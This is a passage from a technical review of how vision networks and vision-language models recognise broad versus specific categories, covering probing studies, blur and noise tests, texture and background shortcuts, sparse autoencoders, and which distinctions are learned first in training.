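Tan and colleagues argue instead that the language model lacks knowledge of the class tree. They replaced each picture with the species name and asked the same questions about the broader levels. Even with the name, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every level right for only 63.9% of the birds and 64.2% of the plants. Models did better with pictures on the class trees where their language models did better with names. Training only the language model further, on questions about plant pictures, raised the score by 20.7 points with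 names and 11.7 points with pictures.

Probes could still recover much of the detail, identifying about 65% of the plants from 4,271 species, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself identified 41.6% with only four options. The probes did about equally well on the image encoder, the projector and the last layer of the language model. The sharp drop in LLaVA-NEXT may not contradict this, because Tan and colleagues probed the activity at the positions that hold the image, whereas Chandhok and colleagues probed the activity that produces the answer. The detail may survive in the image positions without reaching the answer.

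There are several reasons to doubt that missing knowledge is the whole explanation:

- Probes learn from labelled examples of the very categories in the test. A good probe score shows that two species produce different activity, but the model may never have learned which name goes with which.
- Language models do know ordinary categories. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, asked questions such as whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, and most models did well. The gaps may mainly concern scientific ranks.
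- When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the species name, it got every level right for 96.7% of the plants, compared with 35.5% from pictures. They accept that its language model is probably not the bottleneck, and limit their conclusion to open models.

A model can also learn the taxonomy and recognise a species without combining the two to work out the broader groups. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list a plant's full classification from a picture. When it got the species right, the whole list was right 79.1% of the time. On the same pictures, a version that also received the true species name got 99.5% of the lists right. They then trained a model to name the species first and use that name when answering about any level, which in effect partly restored the table that ordinary classifiers use. On birds, this raised consistent accuracy from 54.6% to 60.7%, while species accuracy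 stayed at about 71%.

The weak point may also depend on the kind of image. Yu and colleagues found that a probe on LLaVA's image features could identify 94.8% of aircraft in satellite images, but the model answered only 60.3% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. For ordinary photographs of aircraft, they blame the image features, because a probe on Qwen2.5-VL scored 62.1% while the model scored 94.8% on multiple choice. That comparison is unfair, since the probe chose among 100 types of aircraft and the model chose from a shorter list.

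### Blurred birds

Yu and colleagues also blurred the bird photographs and tested the models in three ways. The probe classified each image as one of 200 species, so chance accuracy was 0.5%.

| | Clear | Medium blur | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, probe | 85.62% | 79.92% | 70.45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, multiple choice | 74.04% | 70.50% | 64.29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, true or false | 71.49% | 71.06% | 65.55% |
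| InternVL3, probe | 69.41% | 54.43% | 40.00% |
| InternVL3, multiple choice | 61.18% | 59.96% | 55.45% |
| InternVL3, true or false | 62.48% | 61.93% | 61.85% |

Under blur, InternVL3's probe lost 29 points, while its true-or-false score lost less than one. The true-or-false score was only about 12 points above guessing on clear photographs, so the model was making little use of the details that blur removes. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model tolerates blur well. Noise in 15% of the pixels had a similar effect, lowering the probe to 56.28% and the true-or-false score only to 62.10%.

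True-or-false questions can reveal damage when a model starts well above chance. On photographs of aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL's score on these questions fell from 89.6% to 61.7% at the strongest blur, while its probe lost only 7 points. So the probe isn't always the more sensitive test, and a report on blur should include both tests.

Chandhok and colleagues saw a similar illusion of robustness in BLIP-2, an older model. Noise, blur and simulated snow lowered the accuracy of a probe on its image encoder from 98.0% to 95.2%, but the model's written answers stayed about 38% accurate. They suggest that the answers seemed robust because little visual information reached them in the first place.

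Another way to detect the problem is to check which answers change. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models answered questions from twelve benchmarks as the pictures became more blurred. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Among the answers that never changed, accuracy was 93.3% even at the strongest blur. Those questions evidently didn't require the missing detail, or the model could answer them without looking closely. The overall fall shows that enough blur can ruin recognition of everyday objects, not just species.

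None of these experiments measures the coarse-fine gap under blur. The blurred-bird test appears to have asked only for species, since its scores on clear photographs match the earlier species scores exactly, and Yu and colleagues report no class or genus questions about the blurred photographs. Chandhok and colleagues found that out-of-focus blur reduced LLaVA-NEXT's written accuracy on everyday objects from 94.1% to 86.8%, but they report no such test for breeds or species. The two sets of results can't be combined to estimate the gap because the models, photographs and strengths of blur all differ. The missing test would be easy to run because class and genus questions already exist for the same birds.

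### The name a model prefers

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested which category level models use when the prompt doesn't specify one. Two open models saw 28,250 photographs from 565 everyday categories and were asked to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision included the basic-level name, such as "airplane", in its answer for 60% of the photographs, and Molmo did so for 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts in the subject, the shares fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also use basic-level names less often in their own field.

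The evidence for a human-like preference is modest. Sawyer and colleagues checked only whether the expected word appeared, so answers without it could contain a broader name, a narrower name, a synonym or a mistake. The expert prompt also made the models state their profession first, which used up part of the 30-token limit on each answer (a token is a word or part of a word).

The name a model gives is also weak evidence of what it can recognise. A model that calls a clear photograph of a bald eagle "a bird" may still be able to pick "bald eagle" from a list. If it switches from "eagle" to "bird" when the photograph is blurred, it may have lost the detail, or it may only need more evidence before it gives a specific name. A researcher could test this by first asking for a free description and then offering a choice between eagles and other large birds. If the model still picks the eagle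 as often as it did on the clear photograph, blur has changed the name it gives but not its ability to recognise the eagle.

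## Which image features give away the broad category, and when are they shortcuts?

A model that still classifies a badly blurred photograph as "animal" must be using cues that remain after the blur. These could be the object's outline, the curvature of its edges, its texture, the balance of coarse and fine contrast, the colours or the background. Most experiments that isolate one of these cues test people. They show that the cue carries information about the broad category, but a network may not use that information, or may use it differently from people.

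### Outlines, curves and texforms

Animals and manufactured objects tend to differ in shape, and people can use the difference even with unfamiliar objects. In *Perceiving animacy from shape* (2017), people rated unfamiliar objects on 22 shape features, such as symmetry and curvature. A simple classifier could use these ratings to predict which broad class other people saw in each object. Animals generally got high ratings for symmetry.

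The edges inside and around an object also carry information about its category. According to *Edge co-occurrences can account for rapid categorization of natural versus animal images*, statistics on which edges occur together are enough to separate photographs with animals from those without. This may be because animals need compact bodies to move, while manufacturing tends to produce long, straight lines.

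To test whether people can use such features without recognising the object, researchers make "texforms". An algorithm measures brightness, contrast and other statistics in many small windows of a picture, at several scales and orientations. It then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a random-noise image until each window has the same statistics as the matching window of the original. The result keeps the rough form and some of the texture, but loses the clear contours that would identify a fox or a kettle.

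Long, Störmer and Alvarez (2017), in *Mid-level perceptual features contain early cues to animacy*, found that people spot an animal faster among objects than among other animals, even when all the pictures are texforms. People also used how curved the texforms looked to sort them into animals and manufactured objects. In *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that 64 people judging 120 texforms scored an average of 0.40 for animal or object and 0.17 for whether the original was large or small in real life, where guessing gives 0. Kramer and colleagues could also separate animal texforms from object texforms using the activity of a few dozen cells in monkeys' primary visual cortex, where most cells respond to simple features such as edges.

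A person who sees a boxy texform might reason that few animals are rectangular. Zachariou, Del Giacco and colleagues (2018) tried to rule this out in *Bottom-up processing of curvilinear visual features is sufficient for animate/inanimate object categorization*. They chose 29 animals and 29 objects with similar average amounts of curved and straight contour. They matched the statistics over the whole picture instead of window by window, which removed the outline and left something like a patterned fabric. They told 20 people that the pictures were abstract art and asked them to sort them into animate and inanimate, without feedback.

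The participants still did better than chance. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy, so they were probably not following a deliberate rule. Of the features measured, only the amount of curved contour that a program found in each picture predicted accuracy. The two groups had the same average amount, so "curvy means animal" is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the kind of curve may matter too.

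### Texture from a network's own filters

A more recent method measures texture with a trained network. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by how strongly the filters in a layer respond together:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the activity of filter i at position k. Gᵢⱼ is large when filters i and j respond in the same places, but summing over positions discards the locations. An algorithm then adjusts a noise image until it produces the same values of G as the original. Matching only the early layers preserves simple features such as edges and patches of colour, while matching later layers as well recovers more of the object.

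Henderson, Wehbe and Tarr (2024), in *Using texture synthesis to identify the features supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, used this method to compare category levels. People categorised textures of varying complexity at either the superordinate or the basic level. With the simplest textures, they did better at the superordinate level and still recognised some categories, notably "insect" and "vegetable", above chance.

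Henderson, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, found the same coarse advantage with two options at both levels, so guessing can't explain the advantage. People also performed better on simple textures when the objects were natural rather than artificial, and when the images were in colour rather than greyscale. A classifier could also identify the coarse category above chance from scans of people's brain responses to simple textures.

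These experiments are the clearest evidence that simple texture carries more information about broad categories than about narrow ones. But people could identify only some of the categories from simple texture, and the advantage for broad categories may again come from the greater distance between them.

The textures also depend on the network that makes them. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) shows that the same algorithm produces visibly better textures with some networks than with others. It also cites evidence that convolutional networks hold both shape and texture information in their layers, and that the preference for texture arises mainly at the final decision stage. A network that classifies by texture may therefore still hold shape information that it doesn't use to classify the image.

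### Sorting scenes by their amplitude spectrum

An even simpler cue is the amplitude spectrum, the amount of contrast at each spatial frequency and orientation. It leaves out phase, so it doesn't record where things are in the picture. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization of rapidly presented scenes*, Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019) tested whether the spectrum could separate aversive from neutral scenes. They converted the photographs to greyscale, matched their brightness and overall contrast, and summarised each one with 80 numbers, one for each combination of 20 frequencies and four orientations.

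A simple classifier with no access to objects distinguished scenes of mutilation from neutral scenes with 75% accuracy, and disgusting scenes from neutral ones with 70%, where guessing would give 50%. "Aversive" is a very broad category whose members need not share any object.

To test whether people use this cue, Rhodes and colleagues combined the phase of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. One group of participants saw combinations of photographs from the same category, a second saw combinations from opposite categories, and a third saw intact photographs. All 90 participants saw each scene for 33 ms and judged whether it was aversive or neutral.

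Both kinds of swap made people much less accurate. For mutilation, accuracy did not differ significantly between amplitudes from the same category and amplitudes from the opposite one. For disgust, amplitudes from the opposite category pushed accuracy below chance, so people tended to choose the category that had supplied the amplitudes. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that people do not rely mainly on amplitude, which fits the large drop in accuracy even when the replacement amplitudes came from the same category. But the disgust result suggests that amplitudes can mislead people when the phase is hard to interpret.

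This cue is risky for networks because blur and noise also change the amplitude spectrum. A network that has learned to link weak fine detail with one category may respond to the blur instead of the scene. This may have happened to the network that labelled every strongly blurred photograph "outdoor".

### Colour and background

Blur hardly changes the colour of large areas. In the experiments by Tadros and colleagues, a classifier that used only a picture's average colour beat both people and networks at the strongest blur. Large areas of colour often belong to the background, so colour and background cues are hard to separate in ordinary photographs.

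In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested the background on its own by cutting the objects out of ImageNet photographs and filling the holes with plausible scenery. Six typical models still gave the missing object's exact label for 13.3% of these pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 labels. Showing the object on a plain black, white or noise background lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points.

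The wrong answers are even more relevant to the coarse-fine gap. Bersch and colleagues measured the similarity of two labels by comparing their last-layer weights in ten networks, which places birds close to other birds and weapons close to other weapons. About a quarter of the models' wrong guesses from the background alone were among the 25 labels closest to the right one. Across all 35 models, such near misses were 8.9 times as common as in a shuffled baseline.

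A background can therefore produce something like a coarse-fine gap without any object in the picture. However, Bersch and colleagues did not blur the images or score broad categories such as animal.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Researchers often use the word "shortcut" loosely. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) discusses defining it as an unintended solution that still works on the training data. This definition does not specify who decides what was intended. The survey also argues that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be accidental.

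A stricter definition needs both a network and a setting in which someone uses it. A feature is a shortcut for that network in that setting if three conditions hold:

1. The feature predicts the label in the training data.
2. The network's answer depends on the feature, so changing the feature alone can change the answer.
3. The link between feature and label is accidental and breaks in the new setting, so that relying on it causes errors.

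The second condition excludes features that are in the data but the network ignores. Under the third condition, the same feature can be good evidence in one setting and a shortcut in another.

Suppose a network learns to separate animals from vehicles, with equally many of each. In training, 90% of the animals and 10% of the vehicles have a green background. The network might then work in any of three places:

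| Setting | Animals on green | Vehicles on green | Chance that a green picture shows an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserve | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Park with mown car parks | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Farm with animals in barns and tractors in fields | 20% | 80% | 20% |

For the same network, green is valid evidence of the broad category in the reserve, useless in the park and misleading on the farm.

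Blur makes the difference more important. If the object and the background give independent evidence, their odds multiply. A clear tractor might favour "vehicle" by 1,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the 9 to 1 in favour of "animal" from the green field. If blur reduces the evidence from the tractor to 3 to 1, the background outweighs it, even though the network weighs the background as before, and the network answers "animal" at odds of 3 to 1. That answer would be right for 75% of pictures with the same evidence in the reserve, but only about 8% on the farm.

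Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue that the link between an object and its background is not always spurious. Fungus species, for example, grow in particular environments. When they cropped photographs to the fungus, the accuracy of BioCLIP, a vision-language model for biology, fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. Part of the drop may come from imperfect crops, since fungi were hard to locate automatically.

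Background hurt accuracy on Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, because each breed appears with one type of background in training and another in the test. A network trained on whole pictures identified the breed correctly 37.9% of the time, while one of the same design trained and tested on crops of the dogs did so 94.3% of the time. Background helped with the fungi because its link to the label still held in the test pictures.

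### Swapping the background

An ordinary test set can't distinguish valid evidence from a shortcut if its photographs come from the same sources as the training set. One solution is to collect photographs of the same animals in common and rare surroundings, as the benchmark CounterAnimal does. Janouskova and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt classifier and SigLIP2, a vision-language model, on exact ImageNet labels:

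| | Common background | Rare background |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole picture | 87.3% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt, cropped to the animal | 89.2% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP2, whole picture | 92.0% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP2, cropped to the animal | 91.0% | 83.0% |

Cropping reduced ConvNeXt's loss on rare backgrounds from 15.6 to 11.5 points, so background explains part of the loss. The rest may come from scenery left inside the rectangular crops, or from other differences between the photographs, such as the animals' poses, since real photographs rarely differ in only one respect.

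Composite pictures allow more control. ImageNet-9, an earlier benchmark, replaces an object's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, paired eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. Li used twenty classifiers to find the pairing on which they did worst, then tested that pairing on other classifiers with new photographs. Pasting alone can cause errors, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded classifiers whose score changed noticeably. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, with the same objects and backgrounds.

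The average hides large differences. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey, for the 20 classifiers that chose the pairing:

| | Grass | Sky | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Cat | −23.9 | −6.2 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Horse | −9.0 | −3.5 | −8.6 | −13.8 |
| Aeroplane | −44.1 | −5.5 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
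| Truck | −18.9 | −0.5 | −21.4 | −6.5 |

Networks rely heavily on the surroundings to recognise aeroplanes, but seem to rely on them hardly at all to recognise dogs. The scoring may exaggerate the dogs' advantage. Li adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels under each category, which favours dogs because so many of the labels are dog breeds.

Grass makes networks worse at recognising cats and horses as well as trucks, so the results do not show that networks simply treat green as a sign of an animal. They could still use that rule for the broad category, because labelling a cat on grass as a dog is scored as wrong in Li's test even though both are animals. Scoring the same composites as animal or vehicle would show whether they do.

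Bersch and colleagues placed objects on backgrounds taken from less and less similar classes. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as similarity decreased, by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar pairs. Natural scenes usually interfered more with unrelated objects, but in some scenes, more often those with signs of human activity, accuracy rose as the object became less related. When Bersch and colleagues instead measured distance in the WordNet tree, accuracy no longer declined steadily. The effect therefore follows visual similarity as networks represent it more closely than it follows human-made categories.

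### Giving a network conflicting cues

A butterfly-shaped rattle has the outline of an animal and the material of a toy. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, used such animal-shaped objects to test which of these cues matters more. They compared the activity that pictures of 33 animals, 33 ordinary objects and 33 animal-shaped objects produced in the last layer of AlexNet. On a scale where the average distance between pictures is 1, the animal-shaped objects were 0.77 from ordinary objects and 1.18 from animals. Higher visual areas of the human brain instead group these objects with animals.

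Further training to separate animate from inanimate things strengthened the contrast, with distances of 0.38 from objects and 1.62 from animals. Networks trained to favour shape over texture did not group the rattle with animals either. Only training that explicitly labelled animal-shaped objects as animals led networks to group it that way.

An animal-like outline is therefore not enough to make these networks treat something as an animal. The networks are literally correct, since a rattle is an object, while the human brain responds to its misleading shape. This experiment shows which cue dominates in clear pictures, but blur could change the result by removing the texture and leaving the outline.

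### Animals and objects with the same shape

Another test uses round and long animals along with round and long objects, so that shape no longer predicts the category. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, a classifier working from a simple summary of the edges in such pictures identified the type of shape 88% of the time but distinguished animals from objects only 38% of the time. The summary therefore gave no usable clue to the category.

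In *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, Verosky and Cheung (2024) tested two versions of ResNet-50 on greyscale pictures matched in this way. One was trained on ImageNet labels and the other on captions, as CLIP is. Both separated animals from objects with 92 to 98% accuracy, so neither needed differences in overall shape, colour, background or simple image statistics when the pictures were clear.

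When Verosky and Cheung kept only the high or only the low spatial frequencies, accuracy fell to between 53 and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is one of the most important results for blurred images because it suggests that coarse recognition is much less robust once the easy cues no longer help. It is not conclusive, because the filtered pictures were also unlike anything in the networks' training. A full test would apply the same filters to unmatched animals and objects.

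People seem to cope better with this kind of picture. He, Hung and Cheung (2020, *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*) still found strong category-specific brain responses when they showed people filtered pictures of animals and tools with matched shapes.

An even stricter match uses one image for both categories. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) generated pictures that look like a dog in one orientation and a boot after a quarter or half turn. In one experiment, people found a target 108 ms faster when it was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when all the items were from the same category. Silhouettes of the same pictures gave no such advantage, so the pictures' orientation was not the cause. Reviewers of an earlier version of the paper thought the arrangement of parts might still provide some cues. The same pictures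 would make a good test for networks, since a network that relied only on the amount of curvature or texture should give the same answer in either orientation.

### Why a coarse label leaves more room for shortcuts

A crude cue can be enough for a coarse label and nearly useless for a fine one. Suppose a network responds only to a cue with k possible values, and there are K equally common classes. It can then give at most k different answers, and each answer can be right for at most 1/K of the pictures. Therefore

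accuracy ≤ k/K

A background feature with only two values, green or not green, could in principle separate animals from vehicles perfectly, but it could never identify more than 2% of pictures from 100 equally common species. To learn the species, the network needs other features. Real backgrounds have far more than two values, which is how the models tested by Bersch and colleagues could reach 13.3% accuracy with 1,000 labels.

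Training with only broad labels can also lead a network to rely on common features. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) gives the example of a network that learns to separate cats from dogs. With only those two labels, it can do well on most training pictures by using features common to most cats or most dogs. Training then does little to teach it rarer features that would help with an unusual picture, such as a close-up of fur. Labels for individual breeds force it to learn some of these rarer features.

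However, merging classes can also remove a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the label. If waterbirds always appear on water and land birds always appear on land, the background predicts the fine label. Once both classes are merged into "bird", whether a bird appears on water or land no longer predicts its label.

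*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses CLIP's knowledge of the shared broad class, bird, to guide a network that separates waterbirds from land birds. When 95% of the training pictures had the expected background, the network was right 84.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 70.2% for CLIP trained directly on the same task. When all the training pictures had the expected background, the scores were 79.7% and 48.8%. The two systems differ in more than the guidance, but the result shows that a broad label doesn't always encourage shortcuts.

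*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) partly tests whether coarse labelling causes shortcuts. "Coarse" here refers to the size of the boxes that annotators drew around signs of disease, not the level of the category. Boxes for mosaic virus typically covered 43% of the image, often a whole leaf, while those for the five other diseases typically covered between 0.6% and 8%. Wang ran the trained detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato, so any grape disease it detected was a false alarm. Mosaic virus accounted for 65.7% of the false alarms but only 4.9% of the training boxes.

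Wang then changed the boxes and retrained the detector. Shrinking the mosaic boxes to a quarter of their area reduced false alarms for mosaic by 66%. Enlarging the typical box for another disease, black rot, from 0.6% to 40% of the image produced no new false alarms, so coarse annotation made an existing shortcut stronger but did not create one. Each version was trained only once, and the result for box sizes may not carry over to category levels.

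The detector's "mosaic virus" predictions had almost no correlation with the size of the largest green region (−0.09). Wang had first suspected that large green regions triggered these predictions, but withdrew that explanation because of this result. The feature the detector uses is still unknown.

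## Where inside a network does the broad category become readable?

Early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures. These cues help separate animals from vehicles, so the broad category might be readable well before the last layer. Researchers test this by training a small classifier on the activity of each layer.

"Earlier" has three meanings in this research. The broad category may be readable in an earlier layer, a network may learn it earlier in training, or a person may respond to it sooner. These are measures of different things and their results don't always agree, though researchers often treat one as evidence for another.

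### How a linear probe works

When a network processes a picture, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe uses them to calculate a score for each class c:

score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

The probe's answer is the class with the highest score. To train it, a researcher runs labelled pictures through the trained network and adjusts w and b but not the network. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures and repeats the procedure at every layer. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with each successive layer.

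A low probe score in an early layer doesn't mean the information is missing. Each layer works only with what the previous one passes on, so everything the last layer has about a picture was already in the pixels. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the same problem in neuroscience, known as "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful classifier could recognise objects from the activity of the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. A linear probe is deliberately weak, so its score measures how easily the information can be read from a layer. Researchers disagree about how weak a probe should be, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), because one that is too weak will underestimate what a layer contains.

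A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to green backgrounds, and the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero. A probe could detect green backgrounds perfectly, yet the unit would have no effect on the network's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing. To find out whether the network depends on a feature, a researcher has to alter or remove it and see whether the answer changes.

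Information can also become harder to read in later layers. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, probes estimated distances most accurately using layers 5 to 8. Later layers seem to discard spatial detail that doesn't help with classification.

### Broad groups in early layers

The best-known evidence that broad categories appear in early layers comes from Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* They trained a linear classifier on each layer of a convolutional network and measured how often it put a picture in the right group, even if it chose the wrong label. They reported that early layers could separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer, while narrower groups needed deeper layers. They did not give accuracy figures for each layer.

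They also looked at individual units in GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. No unit in an early layer responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some in a later layer did. Some of the later units also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because the two groups appear in similar poses. So even where a probe can identify a broad group in an early layer, it may do so by combining many units, none of which represents the group on its own.

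Later measurements suggest that the broad category is less readable in early layers than earlier measurements indicated. Malashin and colleagues trained probes on ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet pictures into artifacts, animals and others. They trained one set of probes on these three labels and another on all 1,000 exact labels, then grouped the second set's answers into the same three categories.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Probe trained on 3 broad labels | Probe trained on 1,000 exact labels |
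|---|---|---|
| First block of layers | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| Second block | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Third block | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Fourth block | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| Output scores | 92.6% | 95.8% |

The probe on the first block identified the broad category correctly for 73.2% of images. Always answering "artifact" would score 52%, so the first block contains usable information about the broad category. But the probe's error rate of 26.8% was more than six times the 4.2% of the probe on the output scores. Malashin and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and no intermediate layer matched the top layer on broad categories. They therefore found no evidence that the early layers hold enough information to recognise broad categories accurately.

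Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since these probes learned from only 10 pictures per label. Probes that used the full training set did much better, but the difference between layers remained. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, also found that accuracy at telling animals from non-animals rose almost steadily with depth in three convolutional networks. In VGG16, one of the three, accuracy reached 95% at the highest layer, or 97% after further training on the animal task.

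Still, the first block's 73.2% reflects more than a few correct exact labels. If the probe's wrong answers were random, it would need to get the exact label right more than half the time to score that well on the groups. Even the complete network gets only 69.8% of exact labels right, so the first block's probe almost certainly gets far fewer than half. The block's activity therefore does give a rough indication of the broad category.

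Colour and texture could supply that indication. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP to find the word that best described the images that most strongly activated each unit in four vision transformers. In the first layer, the most common labels were colours, and 19 units in one model were labelled "green". By the last layers, almost no labels were colours, and objects, animals and plants were much more common. The labels are approximate, and the study didn't compare coarse with fine accuracy.

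In some vision-language models, the broad category becomes readable later than the specific one. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that information about specific scenes was readable in nearly every layer of LLaVA and InternVL. Superordinate information became readable only in LLaVA's last few layers, and in InternVL it peaked around layers 25 to 28. The researchers read each layer by translating its activity into the model's vocabulary, so the delay may partly reflect when the information can be translated into words rather than when it is present.

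### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only the categories that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without any labels. It turns a layer's activity x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

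‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity in z. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each picture with a few features, and researchers hope each one will correspond to something recognisable, such as whales.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled photographs. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet labels that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet category containing them all. They then calculated its coverage:

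coverage = labels that activate the feature / all ImageNet labels in that category

Most features in layer 24 responded either to a single label or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird, about 12% of the birds in ImageNet. By layer 36, ninety features responded to two or more labels and covered a whole category, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays.

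Those 90 are less than 1% of the 12,288 features available at that layer, and the examples are fairly narrow. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, so a whale feature is much narrower than a general animal feature. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers matched the hierarchy better, but their measurements show the opposite. They studied the class token, a list of numbers in which the transformer gathers information about the whole picture, and in the early layers it contained almost no information about the picture. Those layers may still hold information about broad categories in the numbers for individual patches.

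It is also uncertain whether such features form a proper hierarchy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of autoencoder on three image encoders. For most types, they treated one feature as another's parent if it was usually active when the other was. The resulting hierarchies mostly had only two levels, and just one type regularly produced deeper ones.

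Some of the groups made sense. One put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, although it also classed angels as birds. Another, from an autoencoder trained on CLIP, put swimming pools and billiard tables together under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions. So a hierarchy of features can reflect language as well as appearance.

A more serious problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature encodes information that a broad one should encode. Suppose representing a picture of an eagle takes one unit of "bird" and one unit of "what distinguishes eagles from other birds", and the two directions are at right angles. Using two features of standard length adds 2λ to the penalty, while a single "eagle" feature pointing in the combined direction adds only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by leaving "bird" off for eagles,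 even though the original activity still contains everything that eagles share with other birds. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the broad feature stays on but tends to weaken as the narrow one gets stronger.

If blurring a picture switched off the autoencoder's "eagle" feature, its "bird" feature might switch on instead. A researcher might then conclude that the network had fallen back on a broad category, when only the autoencoder's description had changed. An ordinary probe for "bird", trained on the network's original activity, would help to check this.

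### Broad distinctions come first in training

The order is much clearer during training. Alsallakh and colleagues examined AlexNet's errors after each epoch (one pass through the training pictures). After the first epoch, the network tended to mistake natural objects for other natural objects and artifacts for other artifacts. Narrower groups began to emerge in the second epoch.

Malashin and colleagues measured this using relative accuracy:

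relative accuracy at epoch t = accuracy at epoch t / best accuracy during training

ResNet-50's best accuracy on the three broad groups was 97.7%, so it reached 95% relative accuracy when it got about 92.8% right. This took six epochs out of 200. With three random groups of the same sizes, it took 64, so guessing can't explain the difference. The real groups also came first at other levels of the hierarchy:

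| Groups | Epochs to 95% relative accuracy, real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 groups, all pictures | 6 | 64 |
| 72 groups, all pictures | 31 | 114 |
| 2 groups, animals only | 6 | 46 |
| 18 groups, animals only | 48 | 114 |

A network at 95% relative accuracy can still have much to learn about the broad categories. At that point, ResNet-50 had 92.8% coarse accuracy and made about three times as many coarse errors as at its best (7.2% against 2.3%). Its coarse accuracy continued to improve until the end of training.

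A network can learn broad categories early in training without relying on its early layers to recognise them. Alsallakh and colleagues found that units in early layers settled within the first two epochs, and suggested that these units separated the broad groups. Malashin and colleagues tested this idea with probes at several points during training, and those on higher layers always had better coarse accuracy, even early on. In the vision transformer, probes on the first layers did better early in training than at the end.

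Another possibility is that networks learn low spatial frequencies first, and that these are enough for broad categories. Malashin and colleagues blurred the test photographs and compared ResNet-50 after 10 and 195 epochs, and the transformer after 5 and 140. Neither network depended more on low frequencies early in training than later, for exact labels or for broad groups. Researchers have rarely scored coarse and fine accuracy on the same blurred photographs, as this team did. However, they plotted the results as curves and discussed only how they changed during training, so we don't yet have a figure for the gap between coarse and fine accuracy.

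### Why strong distinctions are learned first

Malashin and colleagues suggest that broad categories come first because their features are more common. Fur appears in photographs with many different labels, while a beagle's markings appear mostly under one label, so the units that detect fur get more training.

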